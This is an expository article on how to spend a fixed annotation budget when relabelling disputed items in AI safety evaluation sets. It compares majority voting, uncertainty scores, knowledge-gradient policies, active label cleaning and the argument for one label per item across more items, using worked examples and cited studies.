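# Relabelling Disputed Items in AI Safety Evaluation Sets on a Fixed Annotation Budget

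## Safety labels, disputes and the relabelling budget

A safety evaluation set is a collection of AI outputs, each labelled harmful or safe and usually stored with the prompt that produced it. Developers and outside testers use these sets to assess AI models and the filters, known as guardrails, that screen what models write. The labels come from people who read the outputs and apply a written policy, and who often disagree. Relabelling means buying more judgements on outputs that already have some, to try to get a more trustworthy label. Each judgement costs money, so anyone with a fixed budget has to decide which output to have judged next. Crowdsourcing researchers have developed rules for that decision since the late 2000s, typically assuming that each output has a right answer. Those rules fit safety labelling less well, because harmful outputs are rare in ordinary use and because the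 right answer is sometimes itself in dispute.

An *item* is one thing to judge, usually a model output with its prompt. A *rating* is one person's judgement of one item, and the budget is measured in ratings. The *aggregated label* is the single label that the set's makers compute from an item's ratings, for example by majority vote.

### What the sets are for

One use of safety labels is to rank models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for that chat model, compares four successive models on eight categories of disallowed content. On gore, the newest model avoided disallowed output on 70.3% of the prompts, down from 86.7% for its predecessor, a statistically significant drop. On hate, the rate fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, which was not significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where one model passed and the other failed, so a few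 wrong labels on those prompts can decide the result. Guardrail developers make similar comparisons. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares its filter with rivals on six English sets and places it 2.6 F1 points above the strongest competitor that also works while the text is still streaming. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed harm against false alarms.

A ranking can remain accurate despite considerable labelling error if the error affects every system equally. MLCommons, an independent organisation that runs a public safety benchmark, relies on this. Its automatic evaluator marks too many acceptable responses as violations, but *AILuminate* (2025), the benchmark's technical report, argues that the reference systems used for comparison have the same bias, which removes much of the effect on a model's grade. This argument applies to only four of the five grades,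 because the top grade, "Excellent", depends on an absolute threshold of 0.1% violating responses, or twelve responses in an official set of 12,000 prompts.

A set built for ranking is usually unsuitable for estimating how often a system produces harm. OpenAI builds its hardest test sets around cases that earlier models handled badly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. In the six sets that Lenin and colleagues used, between about 17% and 57% of the responses are unsafe. By contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are messages in which a user may be in trouble. Harmful replies to them are rarer still, because only some of the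 replies go wrong.

An estimate of frequency therefore needs items that resemble real use. In 2026 OpenAI described one way to get them before a model's release, called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, replaces the older model's reply with one from the new model, and counts the failures. A bias shared by all models is still a problem here, because the aim is to measure the failure rate itself. OpenAI acknowledges that when failures are this rare, small differences in measurement can shift the reported rate considerably.

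The third use, training or checking an automated classifier, demands the most of the labels because each item needs a label that can be trusted on its own. A collection of such items is usually called a *gold set*. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compares a language model's labels for risk factors of psychological harm with 2,959 yes-or-no labels that one human annotator gave to 644 responses. The two agreed 92.4% of the time. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how many of the remaining 7.6% were the model's mistakes and how many were the person's. The researchers also chose the responses deliberately because positive cases are rare, so the agreement rate does not apply to ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI may undermine its user's autonomy, includes a similar check on just 50 conversations, with apparently severe ones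 oversampled for the same reason.

### Why people still supply the labels

Language models now do much of the judging because they are faster and cheaper than human reviewers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-sharing platform Pinterest cut labelling time about fifteenfold, and cost more than tenfold, when it moved from human reviewers to a language model. Pinterest still compares the model's labels with majority votes of three people and with a gold set from its own policy experts before launching a new measurement.

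A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a failure rate if someone knows how often it errs in each direction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) considers a large pool of items labelled only by a machine judge and a small pool labelled by both the judge and a trusted source, such as a human expert. The judge's error rates have to be estimated from the small pool, because they can't be worked out by collecting more machine labels.

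*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a panel of different models could replace human annotators. Six models judged the replies to about 350 safety prompts, in English and five other languages. The judges were mostly close to one another on violence and other overt harms, but on advice in regulated fields such as finance, one of them (Claude Haiku 4.5) marked most of the replies unsafe, unlike the rest. Raw agreement could also mislead. A judge called Command-A gave matching safety verdicts on translations of the same advice 98.7% of the time, but scored only 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When nearly every verdict is "safe", verdicts match almost automatically, so the 98.7% is weak evidence of reliability.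 Alpha also tends to be low in that situation, so the 0.09 does not prove that the judge is erratic. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

Better models would not fully solve the problem, because "harmful" is in part a decision about what people should tolerate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which works out how many human labels a mixed evaluation needs, accepts machine substitutes for low-stakes, well-defined questions but treats expert ratings as the standard for normative judgements, including those about safety. Experts are not fully consistent either. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

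### Votes and error rates

The usual answer to unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. For its training labels MLCommons paid three raters per response and did just that. How much this helps depends on how good each rater is, and Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, give the formula for the simplest case. Suppose an item has a true label, and an odd number of raters, 2N + 1, judge it independently, each with the same probability p of being right. The majority is then right with probability

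q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) · p^(2N + 1 − i) · (1 − p)^i, summed over i from 0 to N,

where i is the number of raters who get it wrong and C(2N + 1, i) counts the ways of choosing them. Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The sum is 0.784, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Two more raters bring it to 83.7%, a smaller gain for the same outlay on top. If p is below one half, extra votes make the label worse.

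The calculation holds only if raters err independently, p is the same for every item, easy or hard, and each item has a true label. A single p also doesn't distinguish missed harmful items from false alarms, so it helps to split accuracy in two. In a set where 1% of the items are harmful, a rater who calls everything safe is right 99% of the time but misses every harmful item. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a rater (or an automated judge) flags a harmful item. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the same rater flags a safe item. *Prevalence* is the share of items in a population that are harmful. Pinterest's analysts weight each item by how many people saw it, but here every item counts once.

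### Disputed, uncertain and contested items

A split vote, a wrong label and a question with no clear answer are different things, though the first is easily taken as a sign of the other two. Using the same word for all three can lead to a badly misspent relabelling budget.

A *disputed* item is one whose ratings so far are not unanimous. An *uncertain* item is one whose aggregated label has a substantial probability of being wrong. Disputes are visible in the ratings, but estimating uncertainty requires a model of the raters. An item can be one without being the other. Suppose nine raters, each right 70% of the time, split eight to one on an item that was equally likely beforehand to be harmful or safe. The item is disputed, but the majority is wrong only about once in 380 such cases. If three raters instead all misread their instructions in the same way, they agree perfectly, but the label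 may well be wrong.

An item is *contested* if careful raters who understand the rules would still disagree on its label, however many of them took part. Whether an item is contested depends on the item, the rules and the population of raters. A few ratings give only weak evidence of this, since two raters can disagree because one of them was tired.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement between raters. *Operational failure* means that a rater misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. For example, some raters who were asked to judge a chatbot's replies marked conversations unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, even though the model had responded safely. *Policy ambiguity* means that the wording of the rule allows more than one reading. A ban on "offensive language",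 for instance, does not settle whether a reply may quote such language to teach about it. *Value pluralism* means that raters hold different views of what counts as harm. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the model answered kindly and changed the subject. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The last two sources overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues concede, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose values it will follow. For example, they classed raters' disagreement over models that deflect a bad message instead of rebutting it as ambiguity, although the flat-Earth conversation raises much the same question. Operational failure is easier to separate from the other two, at least in principle. A rater who judged the wrong text would presumably accept correction, which would end the dispute.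 When the rule is vague or values differ, careful raters can go on disagreeing, and the item remains contested for as long as the rule stays the same.

### A running example

An example with invented numbers makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, but doesn't know which or how many. This 1% prevalence is well below that of the usual benchmarks and well above the rates OpenAI reports for mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT messages. Each rater flags a harmful output with probability 0.85 and a safe one with probability 0.05, independently of the other raters. The team can afford 30,000 ratings.

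The first step is to buy one rating for every output. On average, the raters flag 85 of the 100 harmful outputs and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so 85 of the 580 flags are correct. No output is disputed yet, because each has only one rating.

The team has 20,000 ratings left and four main ways to use them. It can re-rate only the items whose current labels are most likely to be wrong. It can collect 20,000 new outputs and buy one rating for each, accepting noisy labels in exchange for a larger set. It can have many raters label every item and keep all their answers, though using more than three raters per item would require a smaller set. Or it can spend part of the rating money on rewriting the unclear rules and paying an expert to decide the remaining cases.

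## The case for relabelling the items whose label is uncertain

Once two out of three raters agree, the third can't change the majority vote. A team that planned to buy three ratings for every item can therefore buy two, and pay for a third only for items where they differ. More formal stopping rules exist, but this one doesn't require an estimate of how good the raters are.

In the running example, rating each of the 10,000 outputs twice takes 20,000 ratings. The two raters disagree about a harmful output with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and about a safe one with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. On average this leaves 25.5 + 940.5 = 966 disputed items, and rating each of these once more brings the total to about 20,966. Rating every item three times would have taken 30,000 ratings and given the same labels. About 78 of those labels are wrong, compared with 510 after a single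 round of ratings.

The team can then use part of what it has saved to buy two more ratings for each of the 966 disputed items. If the majority of the five ratings decides each label, the number of wrong labels falls to about 35. This brings the total to 22,898 ratings, about 7,000 under budget.

Some annotation teams already request a third label only when the first two disagree. The organisers of a hate-speech competition did this but ran short of resources before they had resolved every conflict (*Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, 2021), so a team that uses the rule should reserve enough money for the disputes it expects. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act with an awareness of risk, used three raters throughout, so its results can be used to estimate the saving. On 84 items about the safety of an agent's action, the raters were unanimous on 70 and split two to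 one on 14. Two of the three possible pairs of raters disagree on a two-to-one item, so about nine of the 14 would have needed a third rating. The rule would therefore have required about 177 ratings instead of 252.

When there are more than two possible labels, three raters can each choose a different one. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, this happened on 152 of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher decided the label for each.

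If the team stops labelling an item once two raters agree, it will miss some errors. In the running example, about 35 wrong labels remain, and 27 of them are on items where the first two raters made the same mistake. Relabelling only disputed items won't correct these labels, because the raters agreed on them. To find them, the team needs an estimate of how likely each label is to be wrong.

### Why the most divided items are the wrong target

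Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared several such estimates in *Get Another Label?*, and Ipeirotis and colleagues added two more in their extended version. They took standard classification datasets with known answers (twelve in the original paper), hid the answers and simulated the raters. Each rating was right with a fixed probability, 0.6 in the main experiments. Every item started with three ratings, and the policy under test then chose which items to re-rate, two ratings at a time. The baseline was *round-robin* relabelling, which always gives the next rating to the item with the fewest.

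An obvious alternative is to re-rate the items whose votes are most evenly split, but in the experiments this policy did well at first and then fell behind round-robin. The paper describes it under the heading "What Not To Do". The split is usually measured by entropy, −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f), where f is the share of raters who chose one of the two labels. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split.

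Entropy measures how mixed the votes are, which is different from how doubtful the majority is. Suppose one item has 12 votes to 8 and another has 2 to 1. Their entropies are 0.97 and 0.92, so a policy of re-rating the items with the highest entropy picks the 12–8 item, even though one careless rater could have decided the 2–1 item. A standard correction for small samples, which adds an imaginary vote to each side, changes the entropies to 0.976 and 0.971 but leaves the order the same.

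This problem gets worse as more of the budget is spent. If raters are right 60% of the time, the votes on an item settle at around 60 to 40, and their entropy stays near 0.97 however many ratings the item receives. An item with 600 votes to 400 has an almost certain label but still ranks above an item with 2 votes to 1. Most of the budget therefore goes to a small group of divided items, and the policy never returns to the items that began with three matching votes. At 60% accuracy, 23% of those unanimous labels are wrong, because three raters are all wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064 and all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216.

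The warning is especially relevant to safety sets, because raters stay divided on a contested item by definition. A team that always re-rates the item with the most disagreement could spend most of its budget on items that more votes will never settle.

### Estimating the chance that the majority is wrong

The replacement that Sheng and colleagues proposed treats the share of raters who would call an item harmful as an unknown number θ, which at the outset could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After h votes for "harmful" and s for "safe", the probability distribution of θ is Beta(h + 1, s + 1), a standard curve that narrows as votes accumulate. The uncertainty score is the part of this distribution on the losing side of one half:

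U = min{I(h + 1, s + 1), 1 − I(h + 1, s + 1)},

where I is the probability that θ is below one half. It happens to equal the chance of getting at least h + 1 heads in h + s + 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes it easy to check. For votes of 2–1 this means at least three heads in four tosses, or 0.31. For 12–8 it means at least 13 heads in 21 tosses, or 0.19. The 2–1 item now comes first, as it should. A 3–0 item scores 0.06, which is low but not zero, so its turn comes once further ratings have brought the others below it.

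The score is better for ordering items than for measuring their error rates. It gives a 3–0 label a 6% chance of being wrong, but 23% of those labels were wrong in the simulations, because the Beta calculation ignores that these raters are only slightly better than chance. If their accuracy were known to be 60%, and both labels were equally likely beforehand, only the size of the lead would matter. A 3–0 label would then have a 23% chance of being wrong and a 12–8 label a 16% chance, which reverses the Beta score's order. A team that can estimate its raters' accuracy should therefore do so.

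Even without that information, the Beta score did better than round-robin on all twelve datasets. Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels from each method and tested it on correctly labelled items. Its average accuracy was 76.35% with the Beta score and 73.65% with round-robin. The classifiers were decision trees, and their accuracies are now only of historical interest. But the Beta score uses only the votes, so it applies just as well to labels for a language model's outputs.

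Ipeirotis and colleagues also tried choosing items at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones. This did worse because most items have a small score, and together they were chosen often enough that much of the budget went to items whose labels were already right.

One of their additions accounts for how common each label is. The method starts with a guess at the share of positive items, uses that guess and the votes to compute each item's probability of being positive, averages those probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. If 10% of the items are positive, their formula gives a 2–1 vote for "negative" an 8% chance of being wrong, and a 2–1 vote for "positive" an 87% chance.

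They tested this version on two unbalanced datasets, *sick* and *thyroid*, in which 6% and 8% of the items are positive. Its labels were more accurate than the plain Beta score's on both, and about as accurate on the balanced datasets. The benefit to the trained classifiers was less clear. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, rose from 0.674 to 0.685 on *sick* but fell from 0.889 to 0.875 on *thyroid*. This is good evidence that the adjustment improves labels when 6% to 8% of items are positive, but in the running example only 1% are.

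### Using a model to find suspicious labels

The labels of similar items, as well as raters' votes, are evidence about whether a label is right. If an output closely resembles fifty others that raters called harmful, a "safe" label on it looks doubtful even when nobody has disputed it. Sheng and colleagues applied this idea by training ten small classifiers on the noisy labels and averaging their predictions. They collected new ratings first for the items whose average was closest to one half.

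Ipeirotis and colleagues found that the method works because wrong labels make the classifiers less certain about the mislabelled items and others like them. It worked much less well when the classifiers were trained on perfectly labelled data, because they then kept selecting the same few hard items, whether or not those items were mislabelled.

Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results. The combined score is the square root of the product of the Beta score and the model's uncertainty, so it is low whenever either is low. Average classifier accuracy was 79.46% with the combined score, compared with 78.77% with the model's uncertainty alone. The combined score also beat round-robin on all twelve datasets, whereas model uncertainty alone did worse than round-robin on two.

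A language model can now do the work of those small classifiers. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a system in which one model labels the data, a model checks those labels for errors, and people correct the most suspicious ones. The check missed some mistakes, which slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained on the data. Adding a 10% buffer to the human annotation budget nearly removed this loss of accuracy on four of six datasets.

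Sheng, Ipeirotis and their colleagues simulated all the ratings in their experiments, with independent errors and all items equally hard. They acknowledged that real raters make correlated errors. They also set aside cases with no single true label, such as whether a racy gossip site is for adults only or merely calls for parental guidance. Many disputes about harm also have no single true label.

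### What one more rating is worth

The Beta score has the same fault as entropy, but in a milder form. An item with 11 votes to 10 scores 0.42, well above an item with 2 votes to 1, even though 21 ratings have not settled it and one more is unlikely to. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, therefore asked how much another rating would increase the expected number of correct labels.

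They illustrate this with three items whose votes stand at 2–0, 1–1 and 1–0, and enough money for one more rating. Under the same Beta model, the majority label on the 2–0 item is right with probability 0.875. Another matching vote (probability 3/4) would raise this by 1/16, and a contrary vote (probability 1/4) would lower it by 3/16, so the expected gain is 3/4 × 1/16 − 1/4 × 3/16 = 0. The expected gain for the 1–0 item is also zero. On the 1–1 item, either vote would raise the probability of a correct label from 0.5 to 0.6875, a gain of 3/16, so that item should get the rating.

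The *knowledge gradient* policy always chooses the item with the largest expected gain. It is the best policy when the budget covers only one more rating, but it fails over a longer run. Once every item has a leading label, one more vote can at most produce a tie, so it can't improve any decision and every expected gain is zero. If the policy then defaults to the first item on the list, it keeps re-rating that item indefinitely.

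The *optimistic knowledge gradient* avoids this by considering only the better of the two possible votes. For the three items above, the gains are then 1/16, 3/16 and 1/8. This best-case gain is always above zero, and it shrinks towards zero as an item collects votes, so every item eventually gets its turn. Here is how the three rules score four items, with a higher score meaning an earlier re-rating:

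| Votes | Entropy | Beta score | Best-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 11–10 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 12–8 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 3–0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Only the best-case gain ranks the item split 2–1 above the item split 11–10. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with 21 items of varying ambiguity. With a small budget averaging five ratings per item, the policy assigned ratings mainly to moderately difficult items and fewer to those where the crowd was almost evenly divided. With fifty ratings per item, the most evenly divided item received the most ratings, because the others no longer needed more.

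For a safety team with little money, it makes sense to start with the labels that a few more votes can fix and deal with contested items afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, with an unlimited budget and reliable raters, the policy gets every label right. But they define the right label as the one that most reliable raters would choose. If 52% of reliable raters find a reply harmful, "harmful" counts as correct, and the policy will eventually use a great many ratings to establish that. The proof therefore doesn't address whether a 52% majority should decide what is harmful.

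The policy also did well with real crowd workers. In a dataset of 800 sentence pairs, each pair had ten worker ratings of whether the second sentence followed from the first. A version of the policy that also estimates each worker's reliability reached 92.05% accuracy using 40% of the ratings. The policy had more difficulty when the classes were very unequal. In a simulation where about 94% of the items belonged to one class, it needed at least 16 ratings per item to match a version given the true distribution from the start.

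The choice of items to rate more often also depends on what the team wants to measure. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to estimate each reply's average score when a language-model judge scores the same reply differently from one query to the next. Its method gives the most queries to the replies whose scores vary most. If the judge flags one reply half the time and another 5% of the time, the first needs about five times as many queries for equal precision. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different prices. Both methods give the largest share of the budget to the evenly divided items that Chen and colleagues would leave until last, because the team is trying to measure how divided the scores are.

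### Correcting clear mistakes first

In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) gave priority to labels that are plainly wrong. They reasoned that a clear mistake takes only a couple of new ratings to correct, while an ambiguous item may need many before one answer has a clear lead. Starting with the clear mistakes should therefore produce the most correct labels for a fixed sum.

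Their method trains a classifier on the existing labels and then ranks the items by

Φ = CE(l, p) − H(p).

Here l is the share of ratings for each label, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to each label. The cross-entropy CE(l, p) = −Σ l ln p is high when the classifier gives the current label a low probability. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p ln p is high when the classifier spreads its probability across several labels, so subtracting it moves ambiguous items down the list.

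If one rater has called an output safe and the classifier puts the probability of harm at 95%, the score is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80, and the item goes near the top of the list. At 50%, where the classifier is most uncertain, the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. At 5%, which matches the rater's label, the score is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. Raters then work down the list, adding new ratings to each item until one label has a majority.

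Bernhardt and colleagues tested this on photographs that had about 51 human labels each. They drew each new rating from the actual mix of labels for that photograph, so difficult photographs got conflicting ratings, which is more realistic than giving every item the same error rate. When 15% of the starting labels were wrong, random selection needed 2.5 times as many new ratings as their method to get 90% of the labels right. On chest X-rays it needed three times as many.

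They also compared their ranking with a method from active learning, the study of which items are most useful for training a model. That method favours items on which different versions of a model disagree. It improved the trained classifier about as much as their ranking did, but it corrected far fewer labels. An item can be useful for training even if its label is correct, so a method designed for training data may be a poor choice for an evaluation set.

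In their experiment most relevant to safety work, they gave wrong labels to about 40% of the images in an evaluation set, in a pattern that depended on the image, and used the set to compare two classifiers. The true accuracies were 69.9% and 65.8%, but on the faulty labels the weaker classifier scored slightly higher, 46.5% to 45.9%. After they relabelled 10% of the set, the two scores were nearly equal. After 20%, the better classifier led by 55.9% to 55.3%, though both measured accuracies were still more than ten points too low. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between two guardrails, but not for reporting how often either one fails.

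The formula may not suit safety labels. The X-ray labels were binary, like most safety labels, and the entropy term made so little difference for them that the researchers left it out of the simulation. So the case for moving ambiguous items down the list rests mainly on photographs with ten possible labels. The researchers also concede that a classifier can learn a consistent pattern of mistakes from the labels, and then it won't flag those mistakes.

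Rare classes cause a further problem. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (Khanal, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to medical images in which some conditions were much rarer than others. Relabelling more images eventually brought no further improvement. A classifier that has seen few examples of a rare condition assigns a low probability even to a correct label for it, so correctly labelled rare images look like mistakes. Similarly, a classifier would probably treat correct flags on harmful outputs as likely errors and fail to detect harmful outputs that annotators had missed.

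Khanal and colleagues got better results by adding a second test, based on how much a model's response to an image fluctuates during training. Starting with 17,731 skin images, 50% of them wrongly labelled, they relabelled 3,936 and matched the performance of a classifier trained on clean labels. However, they assumed that the expert who corrected the labels made no mistakes.

### Whether a second rating is new evidence

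Most of these calculations treat a new rating as independent of the earlier ones. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, 2026) relies on this assumption more heavily than most, because its method asks the same rater again. It trains an image classifier on labels from one fallible expert and spends 20% of the budget asking that expert to relabel suspicious images. An image is suspicious if it lies close to the boundary between two classes or if its label doesn't fit those of similar images.

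With 30% of the expert's labels wrong, their classifier eventually reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when random images were relabelled. The next best method, *ActiveLab* (2023), reached 91%. It scores old and new items on a single scale to decide which to rate next.

The mathematics behind the method is less convincing. Al Forhad and Shi give the probability that an item is still wrong after k re-ratings as e^(−α) α^k / k!, where α is the rater's error rate. For α = 0.3 and k = 3, this gives 0.3%. But three independent ratings are all wrong 2.7% of the time, and their majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time. If each new rating replaces the last, the label has a 30% chance of being wrong however many times the rater repeats the task. The improvement in the experiments presumably comes from choosing items whose original labels were more than 30% likely to be wrong.

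They also argue that asking one rater repeatedly is equivalent to asking several raters with the same average error rate. This is true if the rater's mistakes are independent, but not if the rater has a settled view of the item. Suppose that in the running example the same person rates each output twice and gives the same answer both times. Then no item is disputed, the team stops after 20,000 ratings, and all 510 wrong labels remain.

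Al Forhad and Shi also tested a less uniform kind of error, in which the simulated rater confuses similar digits, such as 7 and 1. Their method finished first, with 84.9% accuracy to ActiveLab's 83.7%, though ActiveLab was ahead at two of the earlier checkpoints. But the mistakes in this test depend on the digit, not on the particular image. A rater who misreads a badly written 7 is no more likely to misread it the second time than if they had read it correctly, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption that errors are independent.

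Researchers seldom check whether people give the same label when they see an item again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics, of which 56 reported such a check. The few results available suggest that people mostly repeat their earlier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point, but different annotators' ratings of the same pairs were only moderately correlated, at between 0.45 and 0.69. Repeat ratings are least useful when, as here, annotators are individually consistent but disagree with one another.

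*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found something similar in judgements about emotional situations. How a participant differed from other raters on one half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with how they differed on the other half. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five people labelling toxic text gave similar posts the same label 86% to 91% of the time on average. Independent errors at a rate of 30% would have produced matching labels 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But very accurate raters would also be consistent, and the researchers drew no statistical conclusions from such a small team.

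A second round of annotation can still be worth paying for. When annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) rescored 250 texts, their scores changed most where they had disagreed most, and the correlation between two of them rose to 0.68. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that a second pass over translation errors improved the annotations, whether the original rater or someone else did it. But the raters could see the earlier annotations, so they were revising them rather than annotating independently. A minority of raters also tended to accept false errors that the researchers had planted.

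A team that relabels uncertain items should therefore get each new rating from a different person. If it has to ask the same person again, the new answer should replace the old vote. Different people can still misunderstand an item in the same way, and a score based only on votes will then rank that item among the last to check.

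## The case for one label each and more items

Relabelling policies try to make each item's label correct, but a team that only wants to know which of two guardrails is more accurate may not need that. A wrong label can count against either guardrail, and over many items much of the error cancels out. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) formalizes this observation in a theorem about binary classifiers, which give one of two answers, such as "harmful" or "safe". If the budget is large enough, collecting one rating on each of many items is more likely to identify the better of two classifiers than taking a majority vote on each of fewer items.

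In the running example, the team would use its remaining 20,000 ratings on 20,000 new outputs. About 1,530 of the resulting 30,000 labels would be wrong, compared with about 78 of 10,000 if three people rated each of the original outputs. By the theorem, the larger set is still better for comparing accuracy, provided that the theorem's assumptions hold. Evaluations commonly combine several ratings per item instead, and Dorner and Hardt mention the safety tests of Meta's Llama 2 model as an example.

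### How the theorem works

Dorner and Hardt give each item a score G, the *gap indicator*. G is 1 if only the better classifier matches the item's label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two classifiers give the same answer. The better classifier wins the comparison if these scores add up to more than zero.

Suppose the worse classifier is right with probability p, the better one with probability p + ε, and each label with probability q, all independently. The better classifier alone is right on a share (p + ε)(1 − p) of the items, and the worse one alone on a share p(1 − p − ε). The difference between these shares is ε. A correct label gives the point to the classifier that was right, and a wrong label gives it to the other, so the average score is

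E[G] = qε − (1 − q)ε = (2q − 1)ε.

When raters are right 70% of the time, a true ten-point margin between two classifiers shrinks to an average of four points, still in favour of the better classifier. A majority vote of three such raters is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the average margin to 5.7 points, but the same budget then labels only a third as many items.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray, makes the two options comparable. On a set of n items, the probability that the better classifier fails to win is at most exp(−n E[G]² / 2). The bound therefore depends on the number of items times the squared average score. Tripling the number of items gives a better bound than tripling the ratings if

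√3 > (2M − 1) / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q),

where M is the accuracy of the three-rater vote. The right-hand side is never more than 1.5, and √3 is about 1.73, so the larger set always has the better bound. For raters who are right 70% of the time, the right-hand side is 1.42, and its square is 2.02. An item with three ratings is then worth about two items with one rating each, but costs three ratings.

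This isn't yet a proof, because one of the two bounds could be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt complete the argument with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the error probability falls as the set grows. For example, a team with a budget of 900 ratings might compare two guardrails that are right 80% and 90% of the time and err independently, using raters who are right 70% of the time. By a normal approximation, the better guardrail fails to come out ahead about 1% of the time with one rating on each of 900 items, and about 3% with three ratings on each of 300 items.

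The advantage grows with the number of classifiers being compared. With 1,500 ratings, one per item, from raters who are right 75% of the time, Dorner and Hardt can guarantee a 95% chance of finding the best of 17 classifiers, if the best is right 85% of the time and the others 75%. With three ratings per item, the same calculation gives that guarantee for only three classifiers.

The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" budgets, without saying how large. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for every budget, and they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer. The voted sets had between 1 and 1,001 items, with three or eleven raters per item, and each of the five probabilities that describe the classifiers and labels took 50 values. Wherever their assumptions held, voting never beat single labels by more than about one part in a trillion, a difference they attribute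 to rounding. A small budget is therefore a poor reason to reject the advice, and whether the assumptions hold matters more.

### Which labels count as correct

Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one most of the rater population would choose. A randomly chosen rater is then more likely to be right than wrong on any item where the population is not exactly tied. As in Chen and colleagues' proof, an item that would split raters 52% to 48% has a correct label.

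The assumption can fail if the written policy, rather than the crowd, determines what is harmful. Raters who judge the user's message instead of the model's reply may be wrong about most items of a certain kind, and collecting more votes per item or labelling more items would not correct the mistake. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend buying several ratings for a small sample, to correct the instructions and the choice of raters, before switching to single ratings.

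That first sample can also show whether the ratings are informative enough to be useful. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* relabelled nine highly cited evaluation datasets and found that the majority votes in three of them had zero reliability because the raters disagreed so much. A set with only one rating per item does not directly show whether its ratings are this unreliable. By the Hoeffding bound, raters who are right 55% of the time need 16 times as many items as raters who are right 70% of the time.

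### When label errors favour the worse classifier

The theorem also requires labels to be at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. In Dorner and Hardt's example, this condition fails because the worse classifier was trained on part of the test set and learned some of its wrong labels. A guardrail trained on other labels from the same raters could benefit in a similar way if it has learned their habits.

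Safety sets can break this condition without any such contamination. In the running example, raters are right about 85% of harmful outputs and 95% of safe ones. Suppose they label a benchmark that is about half harmful. Guardrail A catches harmful items, 6% of the set, that guardrail B misses. B correctly passes safe items, 5% of the set, that A flags. They agree on everything else, so A is one percentage point more accurate. With one rating per item, the average measured gap is

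0.70 × 6% − 0.90 × 5% = −0.3 points,

where 0.70 and 0.90 are the values of 2q − 1 for harmful and safe items. B comes out ahead, and a larger set only makes this wrong result more certain. A vote of three raters is right about 93.9% of harmful items and 99.3% of safe ones, which changes the average gap to +0.3 points and puts A ahead.

This kind of reversal happens only when two guardrails perform about equally well and the more cautious one is slightly better. Such pairs are probably common, because guardrails differ largely in how readily they flag. But even when labels are less accurate on the better classifier's side, voting isn't always the better choice. Single ratings did better in two thirds of such cases in Dorner and Hardt's computer search.

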